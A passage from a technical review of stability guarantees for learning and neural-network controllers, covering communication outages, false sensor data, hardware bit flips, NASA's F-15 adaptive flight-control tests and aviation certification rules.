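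Their basic result assumes that an update gets through the instant an outage ends. A real controller has to wait for its next attempt, so each outage can add a further period of outdated control. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore limit how often outages begin as well as how long they last. Suppose that outages begin on average no more than once every τ_D seconds and take up no more than a fraction 1/T of the time, with an allowance for bursts in both cases. The loop is input-to-state stable if

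Δ/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

Here Δ is the longest wait between attempts during an outage. V decays at a rate of at least ω₁ while communication works and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while it does not. In the scalar loop, ln 4 and ln 1.44 take the place of ω₁ and ω₂, and the right-hand side is again 0.79.

The guaranteed tolerance can be much lower. For an unstable plant with two state variables and a standard optimal controller, the right-hand side was only 0.032. If outages began once a second and the controller retried every 0.01 seconds, the first term would be 0.01, and the guarantee would cover outages for only about 2.2% of the time. Sampling about twice as often raised the right-hand side to 0.055, and a different controller raised it to 0.097.

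In a simulation with this last controller, the plant remained stable even though random outages blocked communication about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi attribute much of the gap between this result and the proof's guarantee to their loose bound on the growth of V. With the optimal controller, the proof allows V to grow at a rate of about 15 per second during an outage, but with no command the squared length of the state would grow at a rate of at most 3. Part of the gap may remain even with a tighter bound, because the proof covers the worst pattern of outages and the simulation used a random one.

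Without disturbances, the plant can remain stable through outages that keep getting longer, as long as their share of total time stays small. Each outage starts with the state closer to the target, so it does less harm. A persistent disturbance removes this advantage, and no controller can then keep an unstable plant input-to-state stable through outages of unlimited length.

De Persis and Tesi extended the approach to nonlinear plants in *On resilient control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014), which gives the largest share of time a loop can go without feedback. *Robust Stabilization of Resource Limited Networked Control Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attack* (2019) counts outages in steps, as the scalar example does.

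The proofs assume limits on outages, which in practice have to come from the communication system, for instance through filtering or spreading the signal over many frequencies. If an attacker can jam the link permanently, a plant that is unstable by itself will diverge under any remote controller.

### Late commands and long gaps

De Persis and Tesi's actuator holds the last command it received instead of switching to zero. The better choice depends on how long the gap lasts, as the scalar loop without an actuator limit shows.

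| Commands in the scalar loop | Effect on the deviation |
|---|---|
| Every command arrives on time | halves each step |
| Every command is one step late | shrinks by about 16% a step on average |
| Every command is two steps late | grows by about 6% a step on average |
| One command every three steps, held in between | shrinks by 18% every three steps |
| One command every four steps, held in between | grows by 68% every four steps |
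| One command every four steps, zero in between | shrinks by 14% every four steps |

Late commands can do more harm than missing ones. The loop diverges when every command arrives two steps late, but it converges when three in four commands are lost and the actuator applies zero in their place. A controller that knows the delay can use the plant's model to predict the present state, although the prediction is only as accurate as the model. The proof must also change, because the next state now depends on earlier states, which V must include.

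*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves stability for neural controllers that receive measurements at irregular intervals. The proof requires V to fall from one measurement to the next, but not at every step in between. In the scalar loop with commands held for three steps, V goes from 1 to 0.25, 0.01 and then 0.67, so it rises at the last step but stays below its starting value. To allow for such rises, the proof adds to V a second function that has the same value at both ends of the interval and so cancels out when the two ends are compared.

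The method was tested on a simulated pendulum, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 units that was trained to imitate a model predictive controller. A trigger checked the state every one to four steps of 0.01 seconds and sent it to the network only if it had changed enough since the last transmission. Over 800 steps, the number of transmissions fell from 739 when the trigger checked every step to 179 when it checked every fourth step. The certified region also shrank with less frequent checks.

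Most of this saving comes from checking less often, not from the trigger. Checking at every fourth step allows at most 200 transmissions, and the trigger skipped only 21 of them. Transmitting at every fourth step without the trigger would have saved 75% of the messages, compared with 78% for the full method.

The certificate covers gaps between measurements that the trigger creates, but not those imposed by an attacker or a faulty link. If the trigger sends a measurement and the link drops it, the network keeps using old data even though the proof's condition for doing so no longer holds. Ma and colleagues also note that a bounded fault in the plant's equations weakens the guarantee from convergence to an ultimate bound.

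### False readings

If every command arrives on time but the sensor reads too high by a constant bias b, the loop settles at the wrong state, −1.4b, as in the earlier example of a biased sensor. The sensor then reads −0.4b, so V computed from the measurement is 0.16b², about a twelfth of its true value, 1.96b². The measured value is too low because the feedback has moved the plant in the direction that brings the reading closer to zero.

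A Lyapunov monitor that uses the same sensor has the same error. The Simplex decision module in the earlier example hands control to a backup when the next state would leave the set |x| ≤ 4 (equivalently, V ≤ 16). A bias of 3 moves the true state to −4.2, outside this set, but the module calculates V = 1.44 and leaves the network in control. If the bias exceeds about 3.57, the state leaves the region of attraction.

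If the bias has a known limit B, so that |b| ≤ B, input-to-state stability guarantees that the state converges to the range |x| ≤ 1.4B, provided that it stays where the actuator limit has no effect. Even the best proportional gain, 1.2, allows a deviation of 1.2B. To do better, the controller needs information beyond the biased reading.

Adding sensors is one way to protect against false readings. If two sensors disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. With three, the controller can use the middle value, which always lies between two correct readings if only one sensor is wrong. This guarantee fails if the same fault or attacker can affect two sensors.

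The controller can also check readings against the model. From the last reading y(k) and the command u(k), it can predict that the next reading will be 1.2y(k) + u(k). When a bias b appears, the first biased reading differs from its prediction by b. After that, the error is only 0.2b in magnitude, because each prediction starts from a reading that is also biased. If the check has to tolerate model errors of 0.1, it can clearly detect a bias of 0.4 only at the first biased reading, since the bias adds only 0.08 to later errors. The system should therefore not cancel the alarm just because the next few readings look normal.

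Some falsified data agree with the model closely enough to pass any such check. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) limits the damage such data can do. Many controllers respond identically to unfalsified data but differently to falsified data. Among these, the method selects the one with the smallest reachable set, which contains every state that bounded disturbances and undetected false data can drive the plant into. The paper demonstrates the method on a process with four connected tanks.

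### What to do after detecting false data

Detecting an attack does not restore the missing information. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes recovery methods that keep a robot dynamically stable after detection as "largely unaddressed". A walking robot can't simply freeze mid-stride, so the right recovery depends on which feet are on the ground.

The simplest response to falsified sensor data is to ignore the sensors and rely on the model's prediction. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this as a baseline for a simulated cart that balances a pole. Three sensors observe the cart and pole, but only the camera measures the pole's angle directly. The attack detector raises false alarms less than 5% of the time on unaltered data and is assumed to miss 30% of attacks.

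On an unstable plant, prediction works only for a short time. In the scalar loop, an initial error of 0.1 in the estimated state grows by 20% a step and exceeds 1 after 13 steps. Every false alarm also starts this error growth, so a sensitive detector can harm a healthy plant.

A less drastic response is to estimate the false part of a reading and subtract it. Lari (2025), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals*, does this for wheeled robots that drive in formation.

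1. The system turns recent sensor readings into images that show how their frequencies change over time.
2. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, rates the complexity of the signal.
3. The rating determines which of several forecasting models predicts the next reading. Simple signals get a simple model, which saves computing time.
4. The system treats the difference between the forecast and the received reading as false data and corrects the command accordingly.

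Lari tested the framework in simulations of the formation. The framework's main weakness is its last step, because a real event can also make a reading differ from its forecast. If a gust moves the plant in the scalar loop from 0 to 0.5, the system may subtract 0.5 from an accurate reading. The controller then receives a reading of 0 and sends no correction, so the real deviation grows.

*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) adds a Lyapunov argument to this kind of estimate. A neural network runs alongside the existing loop and learns the injected signal, and the proof can reuse the Lyapunov function from the original control design. However, the network learns from a signal that matches the attack only "under ideal conditions", so model error and disturbances also enter the estimate.

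### Learning from false data

A controller that keeps learning can also learn from false readings. In the earlier example of weight drift, replacing the disturbance of 0.5 with a constant sensor bias of 0.5 leaves the equations for the reading and the weight unchanged. The weight therefore still drifts upwards and can destabilise a delayed loop.

The readings are misleading throughout. As learning raises the weight, the measured deviation shrinks towards the target of zero while the true state approaches −0.5. Damping the weights prevents the unlimited drift but does not correct the bias.

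In *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Vu and Doan (2026) designed a learning controller to handle false data, disturbances and actuator limits together. The controller learns a critic, which estimates the long-term cost of being in a given state, and derives its commands from that estimate. Because poor initial weights can disrupt the control loop, the method first uses recorded data to find a stabilising controller, then calculates the critic's starting weights from it. In a two-link robot example, these starting weights improved the loop's behaviour, and the commands stayed within the actuator limits.

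Their guarantee is "practical fixed-time" robustness, which means the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target within a time that does not depend on where it started. This is a kind of ultimate bound, so it allows a lasting error under a persistent attack. For a plant like the scalar loop, such a guarantee could hold only within the region that the limited actuator can control.

### Bounded and unrestricted attackers

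*A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Rajabinezhad and Zuo, 2026) claims stability under unbounded false commands. The controller solves a small optimisation problem for each command, with one condition that makes a Lyapunov function decrease and another that keeps the plant in a safe set. Both conditions include a correction that adapts to the attack. The proof guarantees an ultimate bound and a return to the original safe set in finite time.

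The "unbounded" false signal may grow no faster than exponentially, and the correction has to grow with it. In a real machine, the guarantee would end once the correction reached the largest value that the command channel or the actuator accepts. The evidence that this method is more resilient than earlier ones comes from numerical simulation.

Every proof in this area assumes a limit on the attacker, whether on the duration of outages, the size or growth of false signals, or the number of false sensors. Without such a limit, no proof can guarantee stability for an unstable plant, because an attacker who can replace every command controls the plant, whatever the Lyapunov function. A designer therefore needs to know what enforces the limit.

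Message authentication can help by letting the receiver reject data that an outsider has altered. A rejected message then counts as missing. In the scalar loop, missing data is usually better than false data, because the loop tolerates many missing commands but may not tolerate a single large bias that persists. Authentication does not help if the sensor itself is wrong or if the attacker controls the computer that signs the messages.

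### Errors in the hardware that runs the network

A soft error is a temporary fault that changes stored data without damaging the chip, for example when radiation flips a bit from 0 to 1. The failure resilience of neural networks is one of the five main themes of Zhang and Li's review. The effect on stability depends on which bit flips and how long the error lasts.

Near the target, the two-unit network in the scalar loop sends the command −wx, where w = 0.7 is a weight in its first unit. Suppose the computer stores w in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, which has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction.

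| Flipped bit | New weight | Effect on a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | changes by 0.00000006 | still halves each step |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.4 | shrinks by 80% a step, changing sign |
| Second-lowest bit of the exponent | 0.175 | grows by 2.5% a step |
| Sign | −0.7 | grows by 90% a step |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2 × 10³⁸ | swings between limits, within \|x\| ≤ 1 |

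Changing the weight to 0.175 is more dangerous than the largest change, although it is much smaller, because it makes the loop diverge, and slowly enough that an operator might not notice at first. The largest change makes the network output enormous commands, but the actuator limit cuts them to ±1 and they still push in the right direction.

A flipped bit in a stored weight persists until the system reloads the weight, and the original certificate does not apply in the meantime. If the error affects a temporary result, the command is wrong for only one step. The actuator limit then bounds the harm, and the scalar loop can recover from any such error if |x| is below 3.33 when it occurs.

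If a network's weights are fixed, the system can detect changes to them by comparing a checksum with its original value, then restore the weights from a protected copy. A learning network changes its weights constantly, so this test would flag normal learning as corruption, but learning can also repair some errors. In the adaptive example with one weight, an error of ΔW in the stored estimate has the same effect on V as damage that changes the true weight by ΔW, so the same bound of |ΔW|/√γ on the deviation applies if there is no disturbance or delay and the actuator can deliver the commands.

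## Why can a verified controller still fail in the field?

A correct stability proof can still fail to apply to the machine in operation. The plant model may be wrong, or the machine may meet conditions outside the certified region. The specification may omit something users need, and the software may differ from the controller the engineers analysed. The controller's own actions can also lead the machine into states nobody considered. NASA's F-15 programme is a useful case because its engineers flew several versions of a learning controller and published both good and bad results.

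### A network trained for the wrong nozzles

The F-15's pretrained network had learned the aircraft's stability and control derivatives from data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. According to Williams, the team discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. Any stability certificate that relied on these derivatives would have applied to an aircraft with square nozzles, even if a computer had carefully checked the certificate. Even a network that fitted the data perfectly would have had the same fault.

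When NASA revived the programme in 2001, the team deliberately kept the faulty network to see whether the learning system could find the error in flight. In 2003 an automated 15-second manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that the identification program could separate their effects. Two such manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 for the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, each more than 50% of the pretrained value. The two corrections for the stabilators' effect on pitching moment were also close. The corrections for vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030 for angle of attack and −0.0012 and −0.0006 for the stabilators.

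These were open-loop tests, because the learning system's output did not reach the controller. In an announcement published by SpaceNews, NASA called the identification program "passive" and the flights a significant "proof of technology". The latter is a fair description of the identification, because the program had found a real error from real sensor data and nearly the same pitching-moment corrections twice.

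An open-loop test cannot show how the aircraft behaves when the controller uses what the system has learned. In the scalar plant with a growth factor of 1.2, suppose the controller multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − â + 0.5 at each step, where â is the estimated growth factor, and the learning program wrongly estimates 0.6 for ten steps. In an open-loop test, the estimate goes only to a recorder and the controller keeps using 1.2, so the deviation halves at every step and the log contains a brief error. If the controller uses the estimate instead, the deviation grows by 10% a step, and a state of 2 reaches 5.19, from which the limited actuator cannot recover.

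Williams used simulation to infer the benefit of closing the loop. Adding the corrections to the simulated controller improved the predicted pitch handling from Level 2, which demands extra effort from the pilot, to Level 1, which is satisfactory. This prediction is reasonable for corrections that are already learned and stay fixed, but it does not cover the period when they are changing, or an aircraft with a failed control surface.

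### Closing the loop in 2006

In 2006 NASA let neural networks change the F-15's commands in flight. The controller was a different design, with no identification program, so the 2003 results did not validate it. Three networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to the commands, and each correction was a weighted sum of the network's inputs. The learning law adjusted the weights using the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model. It included limits on the weights and damping proportional to the error, as in e-modification. Dead zones stopped a weight from learning when its error signal was small.

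In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe how two pilots tested the system at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. Software froze the left stabilator at its trimmed position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. The project aimed to improve handling by one level under a simulated failure. In one task, the pilots held a position beside another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

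| Left stabilator | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | not rated | 2 | not rated |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen at −2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen at −4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The table gives the ratings for holding position precisely. A rating of 7 is in Level 3, the worst handling level. Pilot B rated two runs 7, and in both he had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed response keep each other going.

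The second task was to track another aircraft through a 3 g turn with a fixed gunsight, and here the oscillation appeared in pitch. With the stabilator frozen at −2 degrees, learning worsened pilot B's fine-tracking rating from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. With the stabilator frozen at trim, learning improved pilot A's rating for bringing the gunsight onto the target from 5 to 3, although he noticed a tendency to oscillate that he had not seen with learning off.

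A later paper by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, reports average formation-flight ratings of 4 without learning and 5 with it when the stabilator was frozen at trim. In the paper's table, ratings of 5, 3 and 4 give the first average, and ratings of 3 and 7 give the second. The second average uses pilot B's rating for roll, and using his rating for pitch instead would have lowered it to 3.5. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data.

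The pilots were also learning. Bomben and colleagues count the change in pilot A's rating from 5 with the network's learning off to 3 with it on as a marked improvement, but on a later flight he rated the same fault 3 with it off. They suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not yet got used to the milder failures. On this evidence, the network helped in some runs and did harm in others, but the flights did not show a consistent gain of one handling level.

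### Why the network failed to learn the right correction

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the roll oscillation to particular weights. They held the weights recorded at the end of each run constant in a linear model and calculated how the aircraft would respond to the stick. In gentle manoeuvres without learning, the aircraft responds almost the same way wherever the stabilator is frozen, so large differences between the runs had to come from the learned weights.

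In pilot B's two bad runs, a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch network had distorted the response to his roll commands. The weight had grown because it reduced the unwanted pitching that roll commands caused. A weight in the roll network could have removed the distortion by moving from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5, but it stayed near −0.15 because its error signal never left the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The engineers had set each dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft.

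Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded under this type of controller. The oscillation is consistent with such a proof. Suppose the learning law in the one-weight example stops whenever |x| is at most h. Inside that band, the law can no longer cancel the unknown term in dV/dt, so V may rise. An oscillation slightly smaller than h can continue indefinitely while the error and the weight stay bounded.

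The dead zones were large because one input to each of the roll and pitch networks contained the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which is calculated from the same error as the learning signal Z. If this input is roughly cZ with c positive, the learning law changes the input's weight at a rate proportional to cZ². Apart from the damping, this always pushes the weight in the same direction, as in the earlier example of weight drift.

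Delay made the weight growth worse. The networks ran on a separate computer, and communication with the flight computer was delayed by four to five frames (0.05 to 0.06 seconds). This caused tracking errors that no weight could remove, so Z kept returning and the weight kept growing. The larger weight raised the loop's gain until the loop oscillated, which produced more error and faster growth. The engineers contained this with weight limits and wide dead zones, but these also kept the roll network from learning the correction it needed.

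Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input, slowed the learning and added a term that makes the weights decay. They also gave each axis a single dead zone. The old design had 23, so some weights in a network could learn while others did not change. They report that, in flight with failed control surfaces, the new controller performed significantly better than both the old one and the controller without learning. Their paper does not discuss handling qualities in detail, so the result is stronger evidence about tracking than about pilots' opinions.

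### Requirements that the equations left out

The project's goals changed as pilots tried the system. At first the engineers focused on reducing the jolt after a failure and on following the reference model. Piloted simulations suggested that reducing the coupling between pitch and roll mattered more. After the flights, Bomben and colleagues thought that preventing pilot-induced oscillation might matter more still, because the pilots had coped with the coupling better than expected. A stability proof could not have corrected these priorities, because engineers choose the goal before constructing the proof.

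There are established criteria for how closely an aircraft should follow its reference model, but Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found none for how much coupling is acceptable. Without a numerical limit on coupling, a designer cannot write the requirement as an inequality for a verifier to check.

A controller that keeps an aircraft stable can still overload parts of its structure by moving the control surfaces into unusual combinations of positions. After the left stabilator froze at −4 degrees from trim, for example, each aileron moved by more than 5 degrees to stop the resulting roll. NASA kept to manoeuvres with predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit, but some aileron loads reached 84%. The engineers had wanted to run the load model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory and would not have been accurate enough without the adjustments they made after flights.

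The aircraft's structure also affected stability. An early, high-gain version of the controller handled simulated failures very well, mostly without the network's help, but it did not suppress its response at the frequencies where the airframe bends and could have driven those vibrations. Certifying this version with a rigid-body model would have approved a design that was unsafe to fly. With a lower gain, the controller needed the network much more.

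### Better margins from weights that did not settle

The F-15 also had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. NASA could make the aircraft progressively less stable in pitch by reversing this movement. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements of how much stability remained.

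The programme's best evidence that learning made a damaged aircraft more stable comes from a canard setting of −1.5, where 1 is normal. At that setting, a drop in gain of 1.7 decibels, or 18%, would have made the loop unstable without learning, compared with 5.0 decibels, or 44%, with it. Learning also raised the phase margin, which is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, from 17 to 46 degrees.

Tolerance to delay improved less. The tolerated delay is the phase margin, in radians, divided by the frequency at which the loop gain passes through 1. Learning raised that frequency from 1.98 to 3.91 radians per second, so the tolerated delay rose only from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. At the milder setting of −0.5, it fell from 0.24 to 0.21 seconds by the same calculation.

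These margins apply to weights held at their average over each test, a choice that Bosworth calls somewhat arbitrary. In flight the weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. When a pilot repeated the final test manoeuvre at −1.5 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain rose again. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but with less margin at high frequencies, and Bosworth warned that further growth could eventually excite the structure. The learning law did not measure the margin, so it could respond only once oscillations had begun. Margins for frozen weights do not prove stability while the weights change, as the alternating matrices A and B showed. However, Bosworth found that the frozen model agreed well with the flight measurements.

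### Conditions that nobody flew

In the flights that Bomben and colleagues describe, the networks adapted to failures at only one combination of speed and altitude. The original plan included supersonic flight, but the team dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources. The team did not freeze the stabilator more than 4 degrees from trim, because a sudden return to the ordinary controller would then have jolted the aircraft too much. The team tested a small subset of the roughly 450 software configurations that the pilots could select.

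These were sensible precautions for a flight test, but they excluded many of the conditions a damaged aircraft might meet. Bomben and colleagues also report that the system needed a lot of tuning, often in the piloted simulator, which they admit "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If engineers tune a learning controller until it copes with three positions of one surface, that success is little evidence that it will cope with other kinds of damage.

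The software did not fully match its specification either. During tests with the real flight computers, pilots found several discrepancies in the cockpit interface, which the project team accepted to save resources. Engaging the network with a failure selected could take 14 switch and button actions, so the control room confirmed each selection with the crew. A proof about the control law applies only if the aircraft is running that law with the same settings.

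### Accurate networks that do not stabilise

Engineers often judge a network that imitates another controller by its average error on test data. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) found this measure unreliable. The networks learned from calculated optimal commands for an unstable system similar to Burgers' equation, which describes a quantity that flows and spreads along a line. A "surprisingly large fraction" of them failed to stabilise the system despite good test accuracy. In one simulation, the state followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then became unstable.

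The scalar loop shows how accuracy and stability can come apart. Suppose engineers test two networks on states spread evenly between −1 and 1.

- The first gives the correct command plus 0.01 everywhere. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, and the loop settles at x = 0.02.
- The second is exact except within 0.05 of the target, where it outputs −0.1x instead of −0.7x. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.004, but small deviations grow by 10% a step until they leave that band, so the state never converges.

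Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues changed the form of the controller to prevent such errors near the target. Leaving out the actuator limits, and with the target at x = 0 and a resting command of zero, one of their designs is

u = −Kx + N(x) − N(0),

where K is the gain of a standard optimal linear controller and N is the network. Subtracting N(0) makes the command exactly zero at the target, so the target is always an equilibrium. The linear term supplies most of the feedback near it. In simulations, these controllers stabilised the system reliably and remained close to optimal. The form alone does not guarantee stability, because the slope of N at the target adds to −K. In practice the change was usually small enough for the linear controller's large margins to absorb.

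### When deployment changes the data

A network can also be accurate on all its training data and then, once it is in control, take the plant to states that the data did not cover. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses this shift. If a small error in a fixed network adds c to every command, the state settles at a distance of about

c/(1 − φ)

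from where it should be, where φ is the factor by which the loop multiplies a deviation at each step. In the scalar loop φ is 0.5, so the shift is 2c, as in the first network above. With φ = 0.95 it would be 20c. Lippi derives the same relation for many states and weights, using matrices. It is a local approximation, so it describes the start of the shift and not what happens far from the target.

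To show the larger effect, Lippi simulated a joint with the equation

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k),

where w is random noise. A conventional feedback controller first made the joint follow a small wave with an amplitude of 0.3 radians. At 0.3 radians the cubic term is only 0.004, well below the noise, so a network trained on these data could not learn it. At 2 radians the term is 1.2. Lippi then froze the network, added its output to the conventional controller's commands and asked for a much larger movement. The system diverged in 64 of 100 trials.

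In the other 36 trials, the mean squared tracking error was 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, 0.12 with the frozen network and 0.004 with a network that kept learning. These averages leave out the 64 trials where the frozen network diverged, which makes it look better than the controller it was supposed to help. They also don't show how the learning network performed in those 64 trials. The learning network's error rose to 19 when Lippi removed the cap on each update and used a higher learning rate.

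The shift in this experiment came mostly from the new task rather than the network's own actions, because the joint had to move much further than in training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using a network outside its training range than for the claim that deployment always degrades a fixed network. Lippi also tested a conventional adaptive controller with Lyapunov-derived laws. Its error was 0.006, close to that of the learning network, so the problem does not require a neural network. All the tests were simulations of a single joint.

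The F-15 flights offer a subtler example, because the network was adapting to the inputs of a pilot who was also adapting to the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to cancel the roll that a pitch command caused. This made pitch and roll rates rise and fall together, which could have affected what the network learned.

A certificate for a fixed controller covers every state in its region, including states missing from the training data. It still depends on how accurate the plant model is in the states the controller visits.

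### How far to trust a simulator

Zhang and Li reviewed research from 2011 to 2018 and described high-fidelity simulation as a common way to reduce the cost of testing cars. They also found that researchers had put little effort into making tests repeatable, and that no reviewed study focused on defining the test configuration precisely. Without repeatable tests and a precisely defined configuration, another team cannot easily tell whether a good result came from the controller or from the simulator's settings.

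A simulator that is accurate for one fault may be inaccurate for another. NASA's linear model of the F-15 predicted most of the effects of a frozen stabilator well, but was less accurate for the pitching caused by roll commands. The nonlinear simulation overestimated the effects of the canard failures, so the network had less to correct in flight and helped less than predicted.

Pilots' opinions were even harder to predict. From flight data with the stabilator frozen at trim and learning off, one method predicted an average Cooper–Harper rating of 8.4, but the pilots' ratings ranged from 3 to 6. A second method, which predicted Level 2, agreed better with the pilots. Williams had used the first type of prediction to help argue that the 2003 corrections would improve handling. That improvement may well have been real, but its size was uncertain.

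Some groups in more recent work test the same controller in a simulator and on a real machine, which makes the gap between the two easier to see. The wheeled robot of Jäger and colleagues (2026) strayed more than three times as far in reality as in a realistic simulator. Cao and colleagues (2024) also ran tests on a real four-legged robot, and Nesti and colleagues (2025) on a real pendulum and rover. But the tests in all three studies were short, and each study covered only one or two small machines on the ground.

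### What a series of successful runs can establish

If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049. After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The number of failure-free runs needed is inversely proportional to the bound, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million runs.

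The bound applies only to the mix of conditions from which the runs came. If 5% of real operation takes place in icing conditions that the tests left out, and the controller fails every time there, the overall failure rate could be almost 6% despite the 300 successes. The bound also covers only failures that appear within the length of a run. In the earlier example of weight drift, the instability took about 21 minutes to appear under the smaller disturbance, so 300 runs of 15 minutes would all miss it.

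Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Repeating a simulation from the same starting state without random inputs gives the same result, so 300 repeats count as one run. The F-15 pilots improved with practice, which made later flights easier than the first. Changing the software also weakens the evidence from earlier runs, and a learning controller changes itself by updating its weights. If those weights carry over between runs, each run tests a different controller.

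Measurements taken during a run can show more than whether it succeeded. Without learning, the F-15 flew safely at canard settings of −0.5 and −1.5, so counting failures would not distinguish them, but Bosworth measured a phase margin of 47 degrees at the first setting and 17 degrees at the second. Engineers can also compare the model's prediction errors with the largest error that the proof allows. If the errors approach that limit, engineers have a warning before anything fails, though again only for the conditions they measured.

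## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

Civil aviation authorities approve flight software based on evidence that engineers collect before release. The main standard is DO-178, maintained by RTCA, an association of aeronautical organisations. Engineers who follow it write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, trace the code back to those requirements and run tests planned in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows other methods in principle, but *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that developers generally treat DO-178 as compulsory because nobody has defined the alternatives.

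Even a fixed neural network fits this process poorly, because no written requirement explains an individual weight. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also uninformative. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can exercise every neuron. For example, testing the two-unit network in the scalar loop at x = 0 runs all of its code and gives the correct command, zero. The test would give the same result if the weight were 0.1 instead of 0.7, although the loop would then diverge.

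Learning in service adds a further problem. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that DO-178 requires software in the field to behave as it did in testing. They also report the software engineer V. Santhanam's counterargument that adaptive software is deterministic, so the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same behaviour. This is true, but the inputs include everything the sensors have reported since learning began. At 20 readings a second, a ten-minute flight produces 12,000 readings per sensor, and no two flights produce the same ones. The controller may also have to restart mid-flight from different conditions.

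### The gaps that NASA researchers found

Jacklin went through 25 types of evidence under DO-178B, the version then in force, and judged six to be harder to produce for adaptive controllers: the performance requirements, the detailed requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the development records and the overall certification plan. Source code and test results were not among the six. Engineers can document a learning law as well as any other code, but it is harder to say what the law must achieve and which tests would be enough.

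In 2008, the only adaptive flight controllers with FAA approval used gain scheduling, which selects from gains that engineers have calculated in advance for each flight condition. Developers of other adaptive controllers had no approved example to follow, so the FAA and the engineer representing the agency on the project had to decide for themselves whether the evidence was adequate.

Authorities also lacked accepted measures of stability and convergence. Gain and phase margins describe a control loop that stays constant, but a learning controller changes the loop. Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs would fill this gap because they depend on a model that damage can invalidate, they do not show how quickly the controller learns, and few certification officials can follow them. The second objection is too broad, because a proof that the Lyapunov function V falls by a fixed fraction per step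 limits the recovery time. However, the standard proof for a learning controller gives no such rate.

The third gap was in analysis tools. Engineers commonly simulate every combination of selected parameter values. With five values per parameter, three parameters require 125 runs, but ten require almost 10 million. NASA's RASCLE tool reduced the work by searching in the direction where stability falls fastest.

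Redundancy, a standard safeguard, is also hard to apply to learning controllers. DO-178B favours two differently written programs that calculate the same answer, so that a disagreement reveals an error. But two learning controllers may reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way is weak evidence that either is wrong.

Jacklin saw two ways forward, either to require less of the controller or to add tools that monitor it in flight. An autopilot with a wings-level button is an example of the first. It could recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll, but its makers certified it as an aid that the pilot switches on, not as an automatic adaptive controller.

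### The rules in late 2026

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are developing methods for approving machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. All three efforts grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

| Document | Legal status | Learning in service | Level of software |
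|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | strategy, not a set of requirements | a research topic, with low priority | starts with low-risk uses |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 issue | guidance, applied through conditions for each project | not accepted | not A or B at first |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | draft of a voluntary standard | excluded | C or lower |

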